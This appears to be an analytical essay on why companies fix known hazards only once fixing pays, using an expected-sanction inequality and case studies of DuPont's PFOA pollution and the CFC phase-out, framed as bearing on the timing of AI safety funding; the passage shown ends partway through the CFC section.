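# Safety problems that were fixed only when fixing them paid: the historical record and what it implies for the timing of AI safety work

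## What does it mean for a safety problem to be fixed only once fixing it pays?

Makers of chemicals, drugs, software and internet platforms have often known for years that a product or process was hurting people before they removed the hazard. In many cases they fixed it at about the time that lawsuits, departing customers, new rules or a better-selling replacement made the fix worth the money. The hazard may be a toxic discharge, a dangerous pill or a flaw that lets intruders into a computer, and the fix is whatever removes it, including withdrawing the product. This pattern matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because funders have to decide when to pay for safety research. If developers will repair certain faults in their systems for commercial reasons, a funder could leave those faults alone, and would want to know how long the others are likely to go unfixed.

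### Five dates and three lags

Comparing a chemical with a drug or a web browser takes the same five dates for each:

1. First harm: the earliest documented injury or damage.
2. First knowledge inside the company: the point at which someone there who could act learned of the harm.
3. First feasible fix: the point at which a workable remedy existed, whether or not anyone used it.
4. First commercial pressure: the point at which something, such as a lawsuit or a loss of customers, made fixing cheaper for the company than not fixing.
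5. Fix in general use: the point at which the remedy had reached most of the plants, products or users concerned, which may be years after the company announced it.

The gap runs from the first date to the fifth. In an invented example, solvent from a wood varnish company's plants begins to damage the kidneys of people living nearby in 1960. In 1970 a company chemist works out the cause and tells the managers. A filter that would catch the solvent comes on the market in 1975. In 1990 the neighbours sue and the company orders filters, and by 1995 every plant has one. The gap is 35 years. The first ten are detection lag, when nobody able to act knew of the harm. The fifteen from 1975 to 1990 are incentive lag, when the managers knew and the filter existed, but the company did not gain by buying it. The last five are implementation lag, the time it takes to develop or roll out a fix after the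 decision to apply it.

The years from 1970 to 1975, when the managers knew of the harm but had no filter to buy, belong to none of the three lags. Companies can still be to blame for such a gap. A company that would gain nothing by applying a fix has little reason to look for one, so weak incentives can delay the third date as well as the fifth.

The second date is usually the hardest to set. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, could reconstruct what people at the chemical company DuPont knew about the toxic chemical PFOA because litigation had made thousands of internal documents public. Companies that nobody sues leave no such public record. Top scientists, engineers and lawyers at DuPont had signed many of the documents, but none of the documents showed directors or chief executives taking an active part. A date of first knowledge therefore needs to come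 with the rank of the people who knew. If the varnish chemist had kept quiet, or had told only a colleague with no budget, the detection lag would have lasted beyond 1970.

### Why a company leaves a known harm alone

For fifteen years the varnish company can buy a working filter but doesn't. Economists would put this down to an externality, a cost that a company's activity imposes on people who are neither its owners nor its customers. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) explains that a polluter considers only its own costs and profits, so it produces more than it would if it had to pay for the harm to others. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing polluters by the amount of that harm. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the two sides could sometimes bargain instead, with the neighbours paying for cleaner air if it was worth more to them than the pollution was to the polluter.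 This requires clear property rights, low transaction costs, and both sides to know roughly the same things. A hidden hazard fails the last requirement because people can't bargain over a solvent they have never heard of.

Customers who know a product's risks perfectly will pay less for a dangerous one, which gives the maker enough reason to make it safe even without the threat of a lawsuit (Shavell 2008, *liability for accidents*). Without that knowledge, customers are not much better placed than the neighbours living next to the plant.

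Where bargaining and the market both fail, the law can penalize harm. Deterrence theory, the study of how well such penalties work, goes back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789, and Gary Becker gave it its modern form in 1968. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, a reprint of the 1968 article) argues that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this account, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs.

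A calculating offender considers the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, therefore set the fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. If a discharge does $10 million of damage and inspectors catch one polluter in four, the fine should be $40 million, so that the polluter pays $10 million on average. They also show that because inspectors cost money, even a perfectly run system does best to deter somewhat less than this and accept a little too much harm.

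### The company's sum

For a company that is weighing a fix, the comparison comes down to an inequality. It fixes when

*C* < *S* + *R* + *G*

Here *C* is the cost of the fix, *S* the expected sanction, *R* the profit on sales that the company would otherwise lose, and *G* any extra profit that the fix brings in. All four are in today's money, and all four are the managers' estimates at the time, since a penalty that nobody foresees deters nobody. The expected sanction is

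*S* = *p* × *F* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

where *F* is the penalty if someone catches the company, *p* the chance of that, *t* the number of years before the company pays, and *r* the yearly return it can earn on the money in the meantime. Shapira and Zingales use a close relative of this, in which a polluter carries on as long as its benefit exceeds the probability of detection times the sum of legal damages and lost reputation. Their version has no separate term for extra profit, which the cases with a lucrative replacement product will need.

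In the 1975 example, filters would cost the varnish company $10 million, including running costs. The damage to the neighbours comes to $200 million, and a court that learned of it would make the company pay all of it. The managers put the chance of that at 20 per cent and expect any payment to fall due in thirty years. They can double their money every ten years, a return of about 7 per cent a year, so $200 million due in thirty years is equivalent to $25 million today. A 20 per cent chance of paying it has an expected cost of $5 million. Filters would neither win nor retain customers, so *R* and *G* are zero. Doing nothing is therefore $5 million cheaper for the company than buying the filters, and the neighbours bear $200 million of damage that $10 million would have prevented.

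If the company would have to pay the penalty in ten years instead of thirty, the penalty would be worth $100 million in today's money. A 20 per cent chance of paying it would then be an expected sanction of $20 million, so the company would buy the filters. It would also buy them if the penalty were still thirty years away but the chance of getting caught rose from 20 to 50 per cent, which would make the expected sanction $12.5 million. The lawsuits of 1990 make both changes at once. The company's decision can change even if the solvent, the filter and the managers' characters stay the same.

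The chance of getting caught at which the company is indifferent is the break-even probability. It rises steeply with delay:

| Years until the company pays | Weight of a $200 million penalty today | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 million | 5% |
| 10 | $100 million | 10% |
| 20 | $50 million | 20% |
| 30 | $25 million | 40% |
| 40 | $12.5 million | 80% |

Beyond about 43 years it passes 100 per cent, and a company certain of punishment would still do better to pollute. Shapira and Zingales, who made this kind of calculation for DuPont, split the delay in two: the years before outsiders detect the misconduct, and the years between detection and payment. Rewards for whistleblowers would shorten the first. For the second they suggest that courts add interest to damages more readily, and compound it, so that stalling stops being profitable. (Detection by outsiders is a different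 event from the end of the detection lag. The varnish managers knew in 1970, and the incentive lag lasted as long as it did partly because the neighbours did not.)

A larger fine can make the filters worth buying only if the company can pay it. By Polinsky and Shavell's rule, $200 million of harm with a 20 per cent chance of detection calls for a fine of $1 billion, and a thirty-year delay multiplies that by eight. Just making the filters worth buying takes a penalty of $400 million. If the whole company is worth $300 million, the expected sanction can't exceed $7.5 million, and no fine will make the filters worth buying. Shavell considers this a problem of substantial importance, since firms often cause harm well beyond their assets; lawyers call such firms judgment-proof. Companies also have some control over the probability and delay of a penalty. Shapira and Zingales warn that heavier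 penalties give a company more reason to suppress what it knows, so *p* falls as *F* rises. In their account, companies also lengthen the delay with motions, appeals and settlements that bind the victims to silence.

Evidence on pollution suggests that lost sales do not make up the shortfall, even though customers can leave on the day the story breaks. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated an earlier study of share prices after news of companies' environmental violations. Prices fell, but there was no significant reputational penalty on average in either the original data, from the 1980s and 1990s, or more recent data. Legal penalties had meanwhile grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' market value. Shapira and Zingales expect reputation to deter companies when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, which does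 not describe kidney disease that appears decades later in people who cannot trace its cause.

### Five ways a fix comes to pay

A fix that did not pay can start to pay when any term of the inequality moves. There are five common ways:

1. Penalties rise. They can become larger, likelier or quicker, and the table suggests that quicker may count for as much as larger.
2. Customers or advertisers leave, or threaten to. This raises *R*. Advertisers matter most where users pay nothing, as on many internet platforms.
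3. A substitute earns more. A substitute is a replacement product that does the same job without the hazard, say a water-based varnish that sells at a better margin. This raises *G*.
4. The fix gets cheaper. If the price of the filters drops from $10 million to $4 million, the company of 1975 buys them with no change in the law or in public opinion.
5. A rule binds rivals equally.

The last of these works by removing the cost of going first. Suppose that filters raise the price of varnish, and that a company fitting them alone would lose $30 million of profit to competitors without them. Acting alone would then cost it $40 million. If a rule requires every maker to fit filters, that $30 million loss disappears and the cost falls back to $10 million. With an expected sanction of $20 million, the company would refuse to act alone but could sincerely support a law that made everyone act.

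### Profitable in what sense?

A fix can be profitable in two senses. In the strong sense, the fix earns money because *G* alone exceeds *C*, so the company would adopt it even if the old product had never hurt anyone. The water-based varnish is an example. In the weak sense, the fix only avoids a larger loss, as the filters do in 1990.

A company has no reason to give up a fix that earns money, and good reason to advertise it. A fix that only avoids a loss depends on the threat of that loss. The company may drop it if enforcement weakens, or find a cheaper way to avoid the same loss, such as a confidential settlement.

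The weak sense also risks making it true by definition that companies fix hazards only when it pays. If any advantage counts, then whenever a company fixed a hazard, one can say that fixing it must have just begun to pay. To test the claim, one has to date the commercial pressure from independent evidence, such as court filings, sales figures or the launch of a rival product, and then compare that date with the date of the fix. The claim is weakened if companies often act without visible pressure, or if they do nothing for a decade after strong pressure arrives.

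A fix ordered by law is a third case. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, distinguish ways the law can protect an entitlement, such as a neighbour's claim to clean air. Under a liability rule, anyone may destroy the entitlement if they pay a value that the state sets. Under a property rule, they must first buy it at a price the holder accepts. The law can also forbid the sale. Ordinary damages are a liability rule, so the varnish company may pay and carry on, and the inequality describes its choice. A ban removes that option, and the date of the fix depends on when legislators or regulators act.

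*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives two reasons to favor such orders, and both apply to the varnish company. The injurer may be unable to pay for the harm, or may never be sued. But regulators also need to know about the hazard, so a company that hides it delays the ban as well as the lawsuits.

Profit still matters when a law bans a product. Someone has to enforce the ban, and a company can weigh the fine for breaking it just as it weighed the damages. Shapira and Zingales describe noncompliance with regulation as common. Companies also lobby. If the varnish makers already have a water-based product that earns more, they have little reason to fight a ban on the old one and may even ask for it. The ban then mostly requires a switch that was already profitable. So for any fix that a law required, we have to check whether it was already profitable before the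 law took effect.

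## Why did DuPont leave a cheap fix for PFOA pollution unused for decades?

From 1951 to 2013 DuPont used perfluorooctanoic acid, or PFOA, to stabilize the reaction that makes Teflon, the non-stick coating. PFOA is one of some 12,000 fluorine compounds called PFAS, known as "forever chemicals" because they barely break down in the environment, and it builds up in human blood. DuPont's Washington Works plant in West Virginia poured PFOA into the Ohio River, released it through smokestacks and buried it in landfills, from which it leached into wells. By 2003 the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds. Shapira and Zingales chose the case partly because DuPont had an excellent reputation and the means to prevent pollution, so the usual theories of deterrence would rank it among the companies least likely to do such damage.

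### What DuPont knew by 1984

By the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist had found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. In 1970 company scientists called it highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when swallowed. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) compared 39 internal industry documents with the published research and concluded that the industry knew this forty years before the public health community did. In 1978 a company physician noted raised liver enzymes in workers at the plant. By the end of the decade DuPont also knew that the body gets rid of PFOA very slowly, so small doses add up.

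In 1981 3M, which supplied the PFOA, reported eye defects in the fetuses of rats that had swallowed it during pregnancy. DuPont's scientists checked the study and judged it valid. DuPont moved women out of the PFOA area and tested the babies of seven workers who had been pregnant there. Two of the seven had defects of the eyes and nostrils. Under DuPont's own guidelines a defect rate of 20 per cent was alarming, but the company did not tell the authorities or the neighbours about the results.

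Staples, Burgess and Kerns (1983), in *The Embryo-Fetal Toxicity and Teratogenic Potential of Ammonium Perfluorooctanoate in the Rat*, later repeated the experiment at DuPont's laboratory, with some rats breathing PFOA dust and others receiving it by stomach tube. The highest doses killed some of the mothers, but examiners who did not know which group an animal came from found no malformations due to PFOA. *C-8 Environmental Status* (Raines, 1983) reports that DuPont told its staff in March 1982 that PFOA, which the company called C-8, did not cause birth defects, and lifted the restrictions on women. Seven births are too few to show whether PFOA causes birth defects, but a negative result in rats was a poor reason to stop investigating the cases of the two babies.

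DuPont then sent employees to quietly collect tap water from homes and public places around the plant. On 21 May 1984 it found PFOA in the water of Lubeck, West Virginia, and Little Hocking, across the river in Ohio.

### The meeting of May 1984

Managers met at headquarters the next day. Shapira and Zingales describe three options: stop using PFOA, keep using it but reduce emissions, or carry on as before. DuPont chose the third and more than doubled production. The Environmental Working Group, a campaigning organisation, reported that the plant released about 37,000 pounds of PFOA in 1984 and 86,806 pounds in 1999 (EWG, 2003).

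*C-8 Meeting Summary* (Schmid, 1984), the internal memo on the meeting, recorded a consensus that PFOA "does not pose a health hazard at low level chronic exposure". The charts listed PFOA as causing neither birth defects nor cancer. Their history of the chemical included 3M's rat tests and the 1982 all-clear but left out the two babies. They gave an exposure limit for workers but none for the public.

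Schmid therefore named corporate image and corporate liability, rather than health, as the issues the managers expected to decide the question. DuPont was already liable for 32 years of operation, so the managers considered only the extra liability the company would incur by doing nothing from then on. Schmid expected the legal and medical departments to demand total elimination and the product group to answer that it couldn't afford it. None of the options was economically attractive for the Teflon business, but the costs looked small for DuPont as a whole.

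He recorded no final choice, and he predicted that DuPont would eventually eliminate all its PFOA emissions in a way that did not penalize the business. A set of company charts from the following month, *C-8 in Off-Plant Water Systems* (1984), still listed incineration among the programs to pursue and allowed one and a half to two and a half years for it, but DuPont later decided against it. The "1984 decision" may therefore have been a plan that the company later dropped rather than a single vote, though the costs and benefits were the same either way.

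### The sum in 1984 dollars

Shapira and Zingales put a value on each side as of 1984:

| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| DuPont's profits from making Teflon with PFOA | about $1.1 billion |
| Health costs to people near the plant | at least $369 million |
| A furnace to burn off the PFOA | $18.8 million |
| Penalties and settlements that DuPont later paid | about $100 million |

The profit figure starts from the managers' estimate that giving up PFOA would put $100 million to $200 million a year at risk. The health figure excludes environmental damage and covers only the 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts and six diseases that an independent science panel later linked to PFOA. It is based on, among other things, an assumed 21 extra cases of kidney cancer and about one of testicular cancer for each year of exposure, with a life valued at $3.6 million.

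The furnace would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. At a discount rate of 5.6 per cent, the interest rate after inflation, running it for ever would have cost roughly $18.8 million, and running it until 2013 about $15 million. The best course for society was therefore to keep making Teflon and build the furnace, which would have cost about a twentieth as much as the illness.

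DuPont's shareholders stood to lose only what the company would have to pay. The payments came late, and each has to be discounted from its own date at 9.8 per cent a year, the rate on short-term government debt in 1984:

| Year | Payment | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | State fine | $0.2 million | $0.06 million |
| 2005 | Settlement with people who drank the water | $107 million | $15.0 million |
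| 2005 | Health study and medical monitoring | $350 million | $49.1 million |
| 2005 | Settlement with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | $16.5 million | $2.3 million |
| 2017 | Settlement of about 3,500 injury claims | $670 million | $30.6 million |
| | Total | $1.14 billion | $97 million |

The total of $97 million, which Shapira and Zingales round to $100 million, is the 1984 value of the whole series of payments. More than two-thirds of it comes from the payments made in 2005. They also describe the total as the 1984 value of a single $1 billion payment in 2017, but at a discount rate of 9.8 per cent that payment would have been worth only about $46 million.

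Dividing $18.8 million by $100 million gives a break-even probability of 19 per cent. If the chance of having to make the later payments was lower than that, not building the furnace was more profitable, even for managers who knew exactly how large the payments would be.

Delay accounts for most of this. If the same $1.14 billion had all fallen due ten years after the meeting, it would have been worth about $449 million in 1984, and the break-even probability would have been about 4 per cent. Shapira and Zingales test a milder change. Moving every payment ten years earlier raises the value of the penalties to $255 million and lowers the break-even probability to 7.4 per cent.

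### How firm is the 19 per cent?

The break-even changes considerably with its inputs. Seven months before the meeting, Raines had estimated that a furnace would cost $1.2 million to build and only $300,000 a year to run, which puts the break-even at about 7 per cent. Ten-year government debt paid 13.5 per cent at the time of the meeting, which is arguably a better discount rate for liabilities decades away. Applying that rate to both the furnace and the penalties raises the break-even to about 27 per cent.

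A larger problem is that the $18.8 million would have bought only a partial fix. The furnace was meant for the air leaving the dryers for one Teflon product, fine powder. In Raines's forecast for 1983, half of the plant's PFOA went into the river and 28 per cent into the air. Air emissions from the fine-powder process made up 10,400 pounds out of 43,400 pounds of PFOA in all. DuPont had a separate plan to cut the discharge to the river by using another chemical in the process that caused most of it.

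Even if the furnace had prevented only a quarter of the harm, it would have saved about $92 million in health costs, nearly five times what it cost. DuPont executives later testified that incineration would have been the best way to limit the damage. But the furnace would have spared the company only part of the penalties, and none of those for pollution before 1984. If it had spared DuPont half, the break-even probability would double to about 38 per cent. Shapira and Zingales therefore understate their case, because a less effective furnace would have given the company less reason to buy it.

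Nobody knows what probability the managers had in mind. Shapira and Zingales infer that it was low, partly from the EPA's record. In 1991 the agency offered chemical companies a limited amnesty for risks they had failed to report, and received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years together. They also list four unlikely events that led to DuPont's payments:

- Robert Bilott, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies, took the first case through a family connection.
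- DuPont's lawyers wrote candid emails before they understood that courts could obtain them.
- West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a hazard to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill.
- The plaintiffs' lawyers spent settlement money on paying $400 to each resident who gave blood and an interview, which produced a health study of some 65,000 people.

If the four events were independent and each had a 50 per cent chance, the chance of all four happening was about 6 per cent. This is the weakest step in the argument, because it estimates the odds of DuPont being caught the way it was, when the managers should have cared about the odds of being caught in any way. Almost any scandal can be traced back to a series of unlikely events. The four events were not fully independent either, since Shapira and Zingales conceded in their 2017 version that Bilott's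 talent may have contributed to two of them. The amnesty is better evidence because it concerns the whole industry.

The size of the penalty the managers expected is also uncertain. Their 1984 charts listed lawsuits and bad press but gave no dollar amounts, and the letter warning that PFOA might become DuPont's "biggest tort issue" was not written until 1992. Shapira and Zingales grant that the documents contain no clear evidence of a conscious decision to harm people and that DuPont was unsure how harmful PFOA was, but they hold the company responsible for choosing to remain unsure.

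Company documents gave cost as a reason for rejecting a furnace to burn PFOA. At a trial in 2017, DuPont argued that burning PFOA might have released another toxic chemical. The court was not persuaded, and the company's documents included designs to prevent such a release.

The memo can also be read as evidence of a problem inside the company. The Teflon business would have paid for the furnace, while the whole corporation, under other managers, would have faced any lawsuit decades later. Shapira and Zingales reject bad governance as the cause because the choice was good for shareholders too. Both explanations may be true, since a manager whose bonus depends on this year's earnings has a reason to turn down a furnace without estimating the penalties in 2017.

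### Why lawsuits, regulators and reputation all failed

Lawsuits came late because the victims had never heard of PFOA. In the mid-1990s, the Tennants, who farmed next to a DuPont landfill, had cattle die after drinking from a creek. Local regulators blamed how the family cared for the animals. The Tennants sued, and their lawyer, Bilott, noticed a passing reference to PFOA among tens of thousands of company documents. The family settled in 2001, and a class action followed for people who had drunk water contaminated with PFOA.

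DuPont tried to limit what its employees wrote about PFOA, and an in-house lawyer ran workshops on what not to write down. When company scientists asked in 1991 for money to study PFOA's effects, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". DuPont kept testing tap water for PFOA until at least 1989, according to EWG's *DuPont Hid Teflon Pollution For Decades*, but told neither the water utility nor the state.

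Regulators depended on the company for their information. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont helped shape, let chemicals already in use stay on the market without testing unless the EPA had evidence of a substantial risk. Realistically, only the manufacturers could provide that evidence. DuPont reported PFOA under several names, which made the reports hard to connect. The company's own limit for community exposure was 1 part per billion, and it found more than that in water near the plant. A team appointed jointly by the company and the regulator later raised the acceptable level to 150 parts per billion. The state official who signed the first agreement with DuPont later joined the consulting firm DuPont had hired to carry it out.

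When the EPA did act, in 2005, it reached a settlement with DuPont that Gaber and colleagues describe as the largest civil penalty under American environmental law up to that time. By their account, the penalty was still less than 2 per cent of DuPont's annual PFOA revenue of $1 billion.

Shapira and Zingales write that reputation deters a company only if someone finds out about the misconduct, someone spreads the news, the public believes it, and enough customers, investors or employers care. In Parkersburg, the town near the plant, the local media relied on DuPont for advertising, and people walked out of restaurants when the Tennants came in. Serious national coverage began only in 2003. By then, 19 of the 29 people who had sat on DuPont's board in 1984 had died or retired, and the coverage did not connect the other ten with PFOA. An obituary of Richard Heckert, chief executive from 1986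 to 1989, praised him for ending production of chemicals suspected of destroying the ozone layer.

Only one harm exposed DuPont's secret, and it was quick, concentrated and hard to mistake, which is the kind of harm Shapira and Zingales expect reputation to punish. A herd of cattle died in one place, and its owners knew cattle well. If DuPont had lined the landfill or dumped less in it, people might never have traced the slow illnesses in the surrounding towns to the plant.

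All three checks lacked information that only the chemical companies had, so they could not make up for one another's failures, as an honest newspaper can by embarrassing a captured regulator. Once Bilott had the information, he sent it to the EPA and worked to make it public. The coverage that followed drew in regulators and led more victims to come forward.

### How the use of PFOA ended

3M, DuPont's PFOA supplier, was the first to abandon the chemical. It announced that it would phase out PFOA, and stopped supplying DuPont around 2001. Shapira and Zingales trace the announcement to a 3M employee who had reported concerns to the regulator. By 2002 3M had also stopped making PFOS, a related chemical used in its Scotchgard fabric protector. *Emerging toxicological awareness of per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances* attributes that withdrawal to evidence that PFOS persists, builds up in people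 and may be dangerous.

When DuPont lost its PFOA supplier, it began making the chemical itself. Production of a hazardous chemical can continue after one company gives it up, if a customer finds it profitable enough to take over. EWG, which was then petitioning the EPA to act against DuPont, alleged that the company had known since at least 1996 how to make Teflon without PFOA. If that is right, DuPont left a substitute unused for seventeen years.

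In the class action settlement, DuPont had agreed to accept the science panel's findings on which diseases were linked to PFOA. The panel finished in 2012 and named six, among them kidney cancer, testicular cancer and thyroid disease. This made thousands of doubtful claims much stronger. By 2013 DuPont had stopped using PFOA and switched to GenX, another PFAS chemical, which let it keep the Teflon business. Penalties had risen and a substitute had become ready at about the same time, so we can't tell from the dates how much each contributed to the switch. Gaber and colleagues report that American manufacturers had eliminated PFOA from their emissions and products by the end of 2015.

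The gap at DuPont was 35 years if the liver enzyme changes of 1978 count as the first documented harm. The detection lag was close to zero, since the company's own physician noticed the changes. The incentive lag began no later than 1984, when managers knew PFOA was in the tap water and had a price for a furnace, and it lasted at least until the lawsuits of the early 2000s. The last decade combined incentive lag with the time DuPont needed to switch to GenX.

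GenX, the replacement for PFOA, may not be safe. It is supposed to be less persistent than PFOA, but Shapira and Zingales found no conclusive evidence on its long-term effects. Shorter-chain chemicals like GenX accumulate less in the body but may be more toxic.

The rules have tightened since DuPont stopped. In 2016 Congress required the EPA to assess old chemicals as well as new ones. In 2024 the agency set a limit for PFOA of 4 parts per trillion, 250 times stricter than DuPont's original guideline. It also designated PFOA a hazardous substance, which made it possible to sue over cleanup. European regulators listed PFOA as a persistent pollutant in 2017, but proposals there to restrict chemicals in common use have tended to falter under industry lobbying.

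The litigation also spread to 3M. A case against the company had stalled in Minnesota, where courts did not recognize claims for medical monitoring, but it moved forward largely on evidence from the DuPont lawsuits. 3M settled PFAS claims by the state of New Jersey in May 2025. Shapira and Zingales doubt that later payments by DuPont would change their result, because money due after 2017 would have counted for very little in 1984.

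### What would have made the furnace pay

Doubling every penalty would have halved the break-even probability to about 9 per cent, the same effect as making DuPont pay roughly seven and a half years sooner. But larger penalties also encourage concealment, and juries rarely base punitive damages on the odds of detection. In the PFOA trials, the plaintiffs' only expert on the size of the punishment testified about how much money DuPont made per minute. Shapira and Zingales add that very large fines could bankrupt the few companies that are caught and weaken political support for environmental protection.

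A company can also escape liabilities by moving them to another company. In 2015 DuPont spun off the business that had used PFOA into a separate company, Chemours. The Intercept's *DuPont May Dodge Toxic Lawsuits by Pulling a Disappearing Act* (2016) reported that Chemours took over operations with 19 per cent of DuPont's sales and 62 per cent of its environmental liabilities. The judge in the PFOA litigation warned that the move might not shield DuPont.

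Shapira and Zingales favour adding compound interest to damages from the time of the harm, perhaps at the rate the company pays on its own debt. This would reduce the incentive to delay. In the extreme case, with interest at 9.8 per cent on the whole $1.14 billion from 1984, DuPont would have gained nothing by waiting, and the break-even would have been below 2 per cent. The real effect would have been smaller because the harm built up year by year. Current law is much more restrictive. In the DuPont cases, the plaintiffs could get such interest only by showing that they had wanted to settle all along and the company never had.

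Shapira and Zingales propose letting employees sue polluters in the government's name and keep a share of the penalty, so that information comes out sooner. American law already allows this for fraud against the government, with a share of 15 per cent. Shapira and Zingales prefer such lawsuits to rewards for tips because a tip is useful only if the regulator acts on it, and the regulators in this case were slow even when victims brought them evidence. Scores of people at DuPont knew about PFOA, and none of them went to the authorities. One said later that he wasn't going to go against the paycheck that supported his family. A share of the eventual penalties would have come to tens of millions of dollars, but Shapira and Zingales acknowledge that they can only conjecture whether that would have persuaded anyone to speak.

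Other proposals concern what information reaches a company's leaders. After questioning DuPont's chief executive, Bilott had the impression that the executive had not known the worst about PFOA at the time. Such ignorance used to protect directors, but courts in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, have become more willing to hold directors responsible for failing to monitor central risks and to count missing records against them. Shapira and Zingales think that if the PFOA story broke today, shareholders would almost certainly sue the directors for this failure, but they are less sure that the shareholders would win. In 2025 Delaware's legislature made it harder for shareholders to obtain the internal documents they would need for such a suit.

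## What ended the use of CFCs and leaded petrol?

While DuPont was still releasing PFOA into the Ohio River, it won praise for giving up chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, to protect the ozone layer. These compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine came into use in 1928 as refrigerator coolants, replacing poisonous or flammable gases. Manufacturers later put them in spray cans, insulating foam and air conditioners, and used them to clean electronics. DuPont sold CFCs under the name Freon, and by the mid-1970s it owned more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. DuPont could earn a good deal from substitutes for CFCs, provided a law kept CFCs off the market, whereas a furnace for PFOA would have earned it nothing.

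### From the ozone theory to the phase-out

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where they release chlorine. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules, and a thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, recount that DuPont and other producers put $3 million to $5 million into academic research on the theory while asking Congress to wait two or three years. DuPont pledged to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

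Spray makers began dropping CFCs before the law required it. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would take CFCs out of its sprays. Other brands followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Federal agencies banned CFC propellants in March 1978, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). The switch was easy because pump sprays and other cheap alternatives already existed.

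CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and air conditioners than in spray cans. Falkner reports in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s. The best candidates were close relatives of CFCs: HCFCs, which contain hydrogen and do much less damage to ozone, and HFCs, which contain no chlorine. In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend its limits beyond spray cans, and the industry formed a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the proposal. The Reagan administration, which took office in 1981, had little sympathy for new rules. The National Academy of Sciences then lowered its forecast of ozone loss to between 2 and 4 per cent, and DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes.

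In the spring of 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, a loss far larger and faster than anyone had predicted. In 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, ran atmospheric models using the CFC industry's growth rates at the time and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. That September DuPont backed a worldwide limit on CFC emissions, though it still saw no immediate danger. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve CFC production and imports from 1986 levels by 1998.

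Three senators then asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by Greenpeace, quotes his letter at length. In mid-March the Ozone Trends Panel, a scientific review whose members included McFarland, reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent over the northern hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. In 1990 governments replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and the United States later brought its own deadline forward to the end of 1995.

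### Why the substitutes needed a law

By the 1980s, ordinary CFCs were a poor business. The loss of the spray-can market had left American producers with too many plants. Maxwell and Briscoe show that inflation-adjusted prices stayed flat for more than a decade, and DuPont had to give its large customers volume discounts.

The American patents on the first CFCs lasted 17 years and had expired decades before anyone worried about ozone, so they no longer kept competitors out. Mostafa Tolba, then head of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), said in 1990 that the chemical industry had backed the treaty because it would replace unpatented CFCs with new and more profitable compounds. The patents' expiry helps to explain the thin margins on CFCs, but it came too early to explain why DuPont changed its position in 1986, and DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that it had no influence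 on the decision.

Maxwell and Briscoe put the expected price of the substitutes at five to ten times that of the two most common CFCs. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, gives the producers' own estimate from around 1981 as two to five times. At either price, few customers would switch while they could still buy CFCs. But they could afford the substitutes, because the coolant was a very small part of the cost of a refrigerator. If it made up half a per cent of the refrigerator's price, a tenfold increase in the cost of coolant would add less than 5 per cent. Once CFCs were gone, a few large companies that knew how to make the substitutes could sell smaller amounts at better margins. The extra profit *G* in the inequality was therefore close to zero without a law and possibly large with one.

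The law also had to cover foreign competitors. DuPont and other American producers had lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market because of the American ban on CFC sprays, while European companies went on selling CFCs for spray cans. DuPont preferred a treaty to a stricter American law, and its support depended on assurances that the treaty would give the Europeans no advantage. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made it hard for them to undercut those that joined.

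In a 1986 statement, DuPont complained that neither the market nor regulation had provided the incentives to commercialize CFC substitutes. It said that, given those incentives, it could bring substitutes to market in volume in about five years.

### Did the substitutes or the rules come first?

Historians and policy analysts still disagree about what made the CFC phase-out possible. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont backed a treaty largely because it expected to earn more from substitutes than from CFCs, though the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation also pushed it that way. Their argument implies that DuPont would support restrictions only if they also bound its competitors, which is what happened. But CFC margins had been thin since the late 1970s, and DuPont still resisted regulation in the early 1980s. By 1986 a strict American law had become more likely, and Steed and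 the director of the Alliance thought it inevitable unless the industry acted first. Profit therefore explains what kind of rule DuPont wanted better than it explains when DuPont began to support one.

Maxwell and Briscoe also treat the March 1988 pledge as merely speeding up a choice that DuPont had made in 1986. That is hard to reconcile with Heckert's letter, which defended continued production less than three weeks before the pledge. He may have been trying to gain time, since DuPont wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years. Even so, DuPont could have planned a slow, profitable exit and then been frightened into a quick one.

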